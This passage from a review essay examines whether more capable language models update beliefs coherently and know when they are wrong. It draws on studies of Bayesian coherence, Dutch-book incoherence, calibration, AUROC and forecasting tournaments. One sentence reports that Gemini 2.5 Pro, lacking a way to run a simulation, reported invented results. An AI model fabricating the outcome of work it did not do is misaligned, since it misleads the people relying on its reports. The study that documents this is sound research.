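Across all the models, the BCC correlated at .906 with the logarithm of parameter count. It also correlated significantly with scores on four of six capability benchmarks. This is good evidence that capability brings rationality, because nobody trained these models to obey Bayes' theorem and the trend mostly holds within families.

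However, a correlation ignores the size of the updates. A model that always moved a third as far as it should would have a perfect BCC of 1. The slope of the fitted line measures size, and full updating would give a slope of 1. Every model had a slope below 1, and none in the table reached 0.5, so by this measure they all updated too little. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain the shortfall, but it was larger for evidence whose text the model assigned a low probability. Part of it may be a statistical artefact, because the probability of a long phrase depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and this noise in the expected update flattens the line.

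The BCC also checks a model's probabilities only against each other, so a model that is wrong about Shakespeare's readers could still score well. The study covered only base models of up to about 14 billion parameters, whereas people mostly use much larger, post-trained models.

### Fewer contradictions, but not on every check

An earlier comparison of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 found almost no improvement in how well their forecasts followed Bayes' theorem. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked both models to forecast future events and checked the answers for contradictions. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

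| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording the question leaves the forecast alone | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A forecast world record never gets worse in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

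GPT-4 was clearly more consistent on the first three checks. The Bayes check used only 51 sets of questions, so the fall from 68.6% (35 sets) to 58.8% (30 sets) could be due to chance, or it could hide a real improvement.

The high rate of violations on the Bayes check is also partly due to the scoring. Each side of the equation is an estimate of the chance that both events happen, and Fluri and colleagues score the violation as the square root of the gap between the two sides. If a model's answers imply 24% on one side and 20% on the other, the gap is 0.04 and the violation is 0.2. To get the same score on the negation check, the model's two probabilities would have to add up to 80% or 120%. The Bayes row is therefore not proof that Bayes' theorem is much harder for models than negation.

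Imran and colleagues suggest another reason for the null result. Measures that add up errors give better scores to models that make less definite forecasts, and a model that always answered 50% would pass the Bayes check perfectly. If GPT-4 gave more definite forecasts than its predecessor, its errors could stay large even as its updating improved. This is plausible, but they did not test it on the GPT-4 forecasts.

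Fluri and colleagues then tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by prompting it to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on the Bayes check. The increases may be noise, but there was no sign that reducing one kind of contradiction reduced the others.

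Researchers found contradictions even in a system far better than any human at its task. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, estimates each side's chances of winning. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect those chances, yet it sometimes changed Leela's estimate drastically. These transformations moved the evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in only 0.6% of the positions tested. Letting the engine search eight times as many moves before each evaluation cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the consistency check and how large a change counted as a failure. Greater capability, measured here by the amount of search, made contradictions rarer but did not eliminate them.

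### Sure profits from stock forecasts

Checking one rule at a time can miss contradictions that involve several forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar instead test a whole set of forecasts together, treating each probability as the price of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can guarantee a profit at those prices if and only if the probabilities are incoherent.

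They illustrate this with a model's forecasts for a stock's return the next day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a 0.4000 chance that the return would fall between −1 and 0, a 0.3833 chance that it would fall between 0 and 1, and a 0.8167 chance that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two should sum to the third, but they sum to only 0.7833. A bettor can exploit this with a total stake of 1:

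- Buy a third of a contract on each of the two narrow ranges, for $0.7833/3 = 0.2611$.
- Sell a third of a contract on the wide range, for $0.8167/3 = 0.2722$.

If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third on one of the narrow contracts and pays out a third on the wide one. If it falls outside that range, no contract pays. The bettor keeps about 0.011 either way.

A computer finds the combination of bets with the largest guaranteed profit. That profit equals the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a correction is the most that any one probability has to move. In the example, moving each of the three probabilities by 0.011 is enough.

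Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models 14 questions of this kind for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundredfold difference. Making Mistral's forecasts consistent would typically require changing at least one probability by around 20 percentage points.

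The most coherent model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, long before other models in the test such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Release date was therefore a poor guide to coherence in this test. Forecasting accuracy was a better one, since ranking the models by coherence and by Brier score gave nearly the same order (rank correlation of .91).

That correlation should be interpreted cautiously. The models' Brier scores were close together, between 0.197 and 0.216, and some of the newer models may have seen the actual returns in training. Incoherence also worsens the Brier score by itself, so some link between coherence and accuracy is mathematically guaranteed. Correcting the three forecasts in the example lowers their total squared error by the same small amount (0.0004) whatever the stock does, and larger corrections lower it more.

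Coherence also depended heavily on the prompt. In further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Incoherence rose most when the note said that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%, or that they felt optimistic. Mentioning a phone battery at 70% or a morning coffee also made the forecasts significantly less coherent. Someone's optimism might be weak evidence about a stock, but a coherent forecaster who used it would adjust all 14 probabilities together.

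Relevant information could also increase incoherence. Naming the company increased it a little, and adding a news headline increased it a lot. Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar effect with 30 sets of forecasts about politics, technology and other world events. When the forecasts came from separate chats, more than half of the sets would let a bettor make a sure profit, for almost every combination of model and rule. When they came from a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for the open model Gemma 4 31B.

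These models can evidently apply the rules of probability when the related numbers appear in the same chat. People show the same contrast on the Linda problem, where more able people do better mainly when they see both statements together. But coherence within one chat is a fairly easy test, because a model that has just written 0.6 for an event can subtract to get 0.4 for its opposite. Coherence across chats is better evidence that the answers come from a stable view of the world.

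### Adding up over unknown causes

The law of total probability applies when an answer depends on something unknown. If $z$ stands for the possible states of the unknown thing, then

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on this law, again with a separate call for each question. In one item, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the track records in the prompt. For one of them, a newspaper called the Gazette, the evidence puts the chance that it is careful at 0.258. The chance that the plant closes is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

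$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash asked for the overall chance directly, then for each of the pieces, and measured the gap in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) between the direct answer and the sum of the pieces. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A gap can arise because the model's answers shift with the wording, or because its judgments conflict however the question is worded. To tell the two apart, Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings. If the gaps are +0.5, −0.5 and 0, the model is unstable and averaging its answers would cancel them out, but averaging won't remove a gap that is +0.3 every time. Potash estimated the part of the gap that persists across wordings by squaring each question's average gap, taking the mean over questions, subtracting what rewording noise would contribute, and taking the square root. Squaring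 gives extra weight to large gaps, so the persistent figure can be higher than the average gap.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
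| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

The two best models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's was mostly noise, while much of Gemini's persisted. DeepSeek was almost exact on most questions and consistently wrong on a few. Claude Opus 5.5 was much more coherent than the smaller, faster Claude Haiku 5.5. This is the only comparison within one developer's range, and it agrees with the trend for size. The intervals are wide, however, because the persistent gaps were measured on only 57 items.

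All seven models had average gaps of at most 0.055 on self-contained calculations that supplied every number. The gaps grew when a claim was true only if several linked sub-claims were true, and grew further when the prompt used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. On items with both features, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Haiku.

Sometimes a model answered every component question correctly but still got the overall answer wrong. One item described batteries from an older and a newer production line, with slow charging more common on one line than the other. It asked what percentage of batteries would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the rate among batteries that had actually been charged slowly. Its answers to the component questions implied the correct figure, 60.5%.

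Incoherence was a useful warning of error. In every model, direct answers tended to be less accurate on questions where they differed more from the sum, with rank correlations between .40 and .62. But the size of the difference doesn't show which answer is wrong. Gemini's errors were more often in the direct answer, while Haiku's and DeepSeek's were more often in the sum. Replacing every direct answer with the sum would have made answers worse more often than better.

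### Why reasoning helps in one study and not in another

Longer reasoning did not make the models in Potash's study more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned least, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used roughly 9 to 18 times as many tokens and did worse. Models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. When a model reasoned longer on one wording, the gap was not reliably larger or smaller.

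Filbry and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They built an artificial world called ProteinWorld, in which a model must identify one of eight invented proteins from the results of successive experiments. The prompt gives the prior probabilities and the formulas for how each protein behaves, which is enough to calculate the correct posterior after every experiment. In the simple version, the three open models that could run with reasoning on or off gave probabilities far from the correct posterior without reasoning and very close to it with reasoning.

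The smaller illustration has four proteins, all equally likely at first. An experiment gives a reading of −1.47, which practically rules out two of them. The reading is about 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, so the correct probabilities are 97% for Xylocorein and 3% for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 64% and 36%. It favoured the right protein but multiplied the odds by less than 2 instead of by 29. With reasoning, it worked through the formula for each protein and got the exact answer.

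Filbry and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, while Potash compared longer with shorter reasoning in models that all reasoned before answering. A model that has to state eight probabilities immediately has nowhere to write down the intermediate arithmetic. A few hundred tokens may be enough for that arithmetic, and thousands more may add little. Filbry and colleagues saw models reach the correct posterior and then recheck it for thousands of tokens.

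The tasks differ too. ProteinWorld supplies all the numbers in a single conversation, and the models Potash tested were also nearly perfect on calculations of that kind. Most of his other questions required a model to form its own estimates in separate calls. Longer reasoning in one call can't make an answer agree with the model's estimates in other calls unless the reasoning leads to the same estimates each time. Reasoning therefore seems to help a lot with calculating an update and much less with keeping separate judgments consistent.

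Filbry and colleagues used the game 20 Questions to test updating without supplying numbers. The model had to identify an animal, and they compared its beliefs with those implied by its own judgments of how well each answer fitted each animal. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But the model saw the whole history of the game each time, which is easier than Potash's separate calls.

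Reasoning alone failed on a harder version of ProteinWorld, in which no formula gives the posterior. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly decided that it needed a computer simulation, but it had no way to run one and reported invented results. It gave one protein a probability of 85% when the correct figure was 26%. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation, and its estimate for every protein was within about 1.5 percentage points of the correct probability.

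### Updates that are too small or too large

The base models in the BCC study updated too little, but larger models can also update too much. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven models the flips of a biased coin one at a time and asked each to predict the next flip. The models belonged to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and had been through post-training. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after $h$ heads in $t$ flips is

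$$\frac{1 + h}{2 + t}$$

After 5 heads in 20 flips, for example, it is $6/22$, or 27%. As the evidence accumulated, the larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases, but they often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%.

In another task, the models saw 50 film ratings by an unknown user and had to infer which of four types of user it was, then predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues scored the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones from 0 (identical) to 100. The larger models' probabilities were closer to the correct ones for the user's type but further from them for the rating. From the smallest to the largest Llama model, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type and rose from 28 to 53 for the rating. In the Qwen family, it fell from 61 to 47 for the type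 and rose from 37 to 66 for the rating.

Samanta and colleagues interpret the extreme predictions as overconfidence, but they could also result from models following the instruction well. The researchers treated the probability that a model would output each option as its belief in that option. Someone who must predict the next flip of a coin that lands tails 73% of the time should say "tails" every time. A model that follows the instruction well will therefore put nearly all its probability on "tails", even if it represents the coin's bias correctly. The same applies to choosing the most likely film rating. This is less of a problem when the model predicts the user's type, because 50 ratings leave less doubt about the type and a confident answer is closer to the correct one. Asking the models to state a percentage would help show which explanation is right.

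*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) avoids this problem by reading beliefs from the network's activations. The study used post-trained versions of three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, which fills part of the gap left by Imran and colleagues. Each model repeatedly played a simple game against one of two types of opponent, which differed in how often they chose each move.

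A simple statistical model learned to predict the opponent's type from the network's activations just before the network chose a move. At first, these decoded beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much better than the beliefs the models stated when asked, and in Llama 3.1 70B the updates were about the right size. By round 10, however, the BCC of the decoded beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the updates had become too small. Coherence measured over a few steps may therefore overstate how well a model handles a long series of evidence.

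The models also made poor use of the information they had. When the opponent followed a fixed strategy, the best move given the model's decoded belief would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. This is a failure of instrumental rationality, and it means that judging a model's beliefs by its actions can make them look worse than they are.

Other researchers test updating without calculating the correct posterior. They use the fact that a rational person can't predict which way their own belief will move. Someone who expects to be 70% confident tomorrow, after seeing the evidence, should already be 70% confident today. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to reasoning models in biochemical optimisation tasks. The models' beliefs moved most at the first step, when they gave too little weight to their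 prior knowledge and the data replaced most of what they had believed. Later updates were closer to the right size.

A model's beliefs can also drift without new evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row within one conversation. The model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so its average probabilities should stay where they started. Instead, they shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Fine-tuning models to keep these probabilities steady reduced the drift with no loss of accuracy.

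## Whether more capable models know when they are likely to be wrong

More capable models usually state confidence that is closer to their accuracy, but much of the improvement comes from getting more answers right. Evidence is mixed on whether they have also become better at telling which of their answers are wrong. Successive Claude models from Anthropic improved at this, but among other models, larger or newer ones are not reliably better. The best evidence of progress comes from forecasting real events, where the top AI systems now roughly match skilled people.

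### How fewer errors can look like self-knowledge

A model's calibration and Brier score can improve even if its confidence still doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 25 percentage points. If its successor also assigns 95% to every answer but gets 93% right, the gap shrinks to 2 points and the Brier score improves from 0.27 to 0.07.

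Confidence can't go above 100%, so a model's average overconfidence can't exceed its error rate. A model that is right 93% of the time can be overconfident by at most 7 percentage points on average. Overconfidence therefore has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, even if the model gets no better at recognizing when it is likely to be wrong.

To avoid this problem, researchers report discrimination as well as calibration. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives confidences of 90%, 80% and 60% for three right answers, and 70% and 50% for two wrong ones. The right answer has higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. The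 model that always gives 95% confidence scores 0.5 regardless of its accuracy.

A model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out. If a model gives 60% confidence for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 but its calibration is terrible. A user would misread these numbers at first but could learn that 60% means the answer is right and 50% means it is wrong.

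Discrimination gets harder to measure as models improve, because calculating the AUROC requires some wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a small pilot study, one model made no errors, so it had no AUROC. Among the others, GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano but discriminated worse (AUROC 0.79 versus 0.87).

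### Two results on base models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that calibration improves with size. They tested Anthropic base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and measured the probability each model assigned to each letter. The largest models' probabilities closely matched how often they were right. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

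They also had models answer open questions in trivia, arithmetic and coding, then estimate the probability that a given answer was true. Larger models were better at this too. Putting solved examples in the prompt improved calibration more than it improved AUROC, a measure of how well the probabilities separate true answers from false ones. The examples seem to have taught the models which probabilities to use for distinctions they could already make.

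Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found no link between capability and calibration in base models that answered directly. They asked a model each open-ended question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the model was 70% confident in Paris. In more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, these base models were nearly always well calibrated, even those with less than a billion parameters. Their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy.

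Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how base models learn. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from its most likely answer would reduce its training loss, and training tends to find such easy improvements. But this correction requires the model to estimate, before it starts writing, roughly how likely it is to reach each answer. That is feasible for the capital of France and much less so for a long calculation. As this account predicts, base models became miscalibrated on maths problems when they reasoned step by step. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right even when many of the 50 attempts had reached a different one.

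The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to an answer's letter, so the model had to connect its answer to the right label, and small models may be bad at that. Nakkiran and colleagues only needed the model to answer the question. Their result also shows only that calibration takes little capability. A tiny model can be calibrated by being rightly unsure about nearly everything, without being good at spotting its own mistakes.

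Many of the post-trained models tested were overconfident. Among the overconfident cases, calibration error was lower where accuracy was higher. But confidence can't exceed 100%, so a more accurate model has less room to be overconfident, and the difference in error was hardly more than this limit would force. For those models, the apparent gain in self-knowledge may therefore be mostly a result of the limit.

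### ConfidenceBench

People who use a chatbot don't see its token probabilities, so what matters to them is the confidence it states. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models to answer 200 new multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was right. They kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. There were 50 questions of each of four types:

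- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table;
- calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer;
- recall of a single word, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter book;
- unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Each question had four options, so a model that guessed at random and stated 25% confidence every time would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Greater accuracy also improves the Brier score, so it helps to compare each model's score with what it would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. For a model that is right on a share $a$ of the questions, that score is $a(1-a)$. A model can beat it only if it is more confident, on average, in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

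| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 71% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 75% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 76% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
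| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that size and reasoning effort both predict calibration. On the Brier score, the larger Opus models did beat the smaller Sonnet models at each release, and Gemini Pro models beat Flash models. But Opus 4.5 had a higher calibration error than Sonnet 4.5, so its better Brier score did not come from better calibration. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, beat the full model at low effort. It also improved on the score in the last column by more than the full model did at any effort. That may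 flatter Nano, since it gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions and the benchmark treats such cases as random guesses made with 25% confidence.

The evidence on reasoning effort is also limited. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort but scored 0.121 at high effort. Its scores varied by about 0.01 between runs. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident.

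The clearest progress is between Claude releases. Sonnet 4's Brier score was slightly worse than if it had given its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. Sonnet 4.5 did better than this baseline, calculated from each model's own accuracy, by 0.024, and Sonnet 4.6 by 0.069. The three Opus models did better by 0.029, 0.041 and 0.079. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5, so its better Brier score can't be due to fewer errors.

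Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst by a wide margin, although it is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either near 25% or above 80%, and they had little relationship to whether it was right. It is a good counterexample to the idea that newer models are better calibrated, but not to the idea that more capable models are, because it was also the least accurate of the 15 models.

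On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25% confidence and then guess right well over a quarter of the time. They may have had some useful information that their stated confidence didn't reflect, since some colours are likelier than others for a kiosk. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider such underconfidence less harmful than overconfidence in most uses. The unknowable questions also make discrimination easier, because a model can score well partly by recognising questions that nobody could answer from memory, which is a simpler task than noticing a slip in its own arithmetic.

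One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best two models. One person's score is weak evidence of how people in general would do.

### Confidence that responds too little to difficulty

Michael and colleagues controlled the difficulty of their life-expectancy questions by changing how close an estimate had to be. When models had to be within one year of a person's age at death, they stated 34% confidence on average and had a 10% chance of being right. When they had to be within 20 years, they stated 81% confidence and had a 92% chance of being right. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

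The five reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than the six chat models did. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. With each 10-point drop in the best achievable accuracy, overconfidence rose by 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the chat models.

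Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to use specific figures from the official life tables in about 71% of their answers, and OpenAI's o3 did so in half. But two other reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, almost never did. On answers with no sign of memorised figures, their calibration errors were 0.037 and 0.071. The three chat models with similarly few signs of memorisation had errors between 0.084 and 0.270.

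Their results on 86 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test show that capability can grow faster than self-knowledge. GPT-4o got 36% right and stated 86% confidence. The reasoning model o3 got 97% right and stated 82%. Confidence hardly changed, so 50 points of overconfidence became 15 points of underconfidence. A test that measured only overconfidence would have made o3 look far more self-aware than GPT-4o, but the main difference was that the puzzles were easy for o3.

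### Confident factual errors

A model can make fewer confident errors by learning the right answers or by becoming less sure of the wrong ones. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured accuracy separately from how well models' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. It gave 33 models up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The second measure was AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.498 for Google's Gemma 3 1B, one of the least accurate models, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most accurate. Between these extremes, AUROC tracked accuracy much less closely. GPT-5.4 scored 0.649 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.651, while OpenAI's small open model GPT-oss-20B scored 0.793.

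Cacioli then looked at how a newer model answered the questions that an older model had got wrong with at least 70% confidence.

| Older → newer model | Confident errors | Share the newer model got right | Change in confidence on those still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 points |
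| DeepSeek V3.1 → V3.2 | 160 | 38% | −2.0 points |

Gemma's AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771, the largest jump between generations, but the change was mostly that Gemma 4 answered more questions correctly. On the 32 questions it got wrong and its predecessor had got right, its average confidence was still 91%. Opus 4.5 repeated most of its predecessor's errors, but with lower confidence. Some of that fall could be due to chance, because the questions were selected for the older model's especially high confidence. However, the comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 selected questions in the same way and showed no fall, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. That comparison also shows that Anthropic's progress was not steady, since Opus 4.7 fixed more errors but was no less confident in the rest.

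Models' confidence predicted errors better in law, medicine and other applied subjects (an average AUROC of 0.750) than in formal reasoning (0.655) or natural science (0.662). Cacioli suggests, but did not test, that confidence may be a better indicator of whether a model remembers a fact than of whether a plausible chain of reasoning has gone wrong.

Results also depend on how the experimenter asks. For 20 of the models, Cacioli compared these results with those from another set of questions, where the models had to decide whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Models that were good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on one test were no more likely to be good at it on the other. This may be partly because the questions differed as well as the format. Either way, it is risky to conclude from a single test that a model "knows when it is wrong".

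In another experiment, Michael and colleagues showed models a short passage, a question and an invented answer, told them that the answer was their own, and asked how likely it was to be right. Only 52% of the answers were right, but Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% confidence on average. Even if it was completely certain of every true answer, its confidence in the false ones must have averaged at least 91%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 60%, so the newer release from the same developer was much more overconfident. o3 averaged 54%. Telling a model that it wrote the answer may have encouraged it to stand by a claim it would otherwise have rejected.

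### Knowing oneself or knowing which questions are hard

A high AUROC doesn't necessarily show self-knowledge. A quiz contestant could score well by being confident on questions that most people get right and doubtful on obscure ones, without checking their own memory. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using copies of three open models saved at different points in their original training.

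Researchers measured an early copy of a model's confidence on trivia questions and used those scores to predict which of a later copy's answers were correct. The scores distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.85. They contained no information about what the later copy had learned, but questions that are hard for one copy tend to be hard for the next.

Wang and colleagues then looked only at questions that one copy got right and another got wrong. Borrowed confidence cannot separate the right answer from the wrong one here, because it is the same for both. Each copy's own confidence, measured by the probability it gave its answer, did better. After balancing the questions that models had learned against those they had forgotten, the right answer had the higher confidence in roughly 63% to 68% of cases, where chance is 50%. So a copy's confidence did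 partly reflect what that copy knew, but much less than the overall scores suggested. The 32-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the related 7-billion-parameter model on one set of trivia questions and slightly worse on another.

An earlier experiment by Kadavath and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained two models of similar ability on different text and had each predict which questions it would get right. The models were only slightly better at predicting their own success than each other's.

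### Predicting success before trying

An AI agent deciding whether to take on a task needs to estimate its chance of success before it has an answer to check. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model was overconfident. The Claude models that scored higher on a set of capability benchmarks were less overconfident and better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but the Llama and GPT models showed no trend with capability. The less capable Claude models were poor at making this distinction, and most Claude models were worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

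In a second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row. It gained a dollar for each accepted job it completed and lost a dollar for each one it failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. All the models kept predicting success rates above 50%, even after repeated failures. Some still learned to earn more. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for instance, cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth offer, though it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the problem was their overconfidence.

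Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked through longer software tasks, mainly because they slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail. The researchers had expected models to judge their chances better as they progressed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, which is hard to reconcile with their large advantage on the life-expectancy questions. Training on maths and code may teach models more about populations, which they need to estimate a lifespan, than about themselves, which they need to predict their own success. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so current agents may do better.

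### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems. No model can have memorised an event that hasn't happened yet, and a forecaster who always said 95% would do very badly. A good score requires both knowing a lot and recognising which events are hard to predict.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI "bots" compete with a team of ten professional forecasters. In Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the professionals were still narrowly ahead in the spring. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an even smaller lead of 0.26 points per question for the summer. These are the scores of the top ten bots, combined as a team, where zero would be a tie and a negative score means the professionals won:

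| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference of 0.26 points is not statistically significant ($p = .935$), but the two sides may still differ. The $p$-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true difference could be roughly 6 points in either direction. That range still excludes a deficit like the one in 2025.

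The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion with its own benchmark, ForecastBench. It announced in July that AI agents were probably as good as skilled human forecasters, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the result, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

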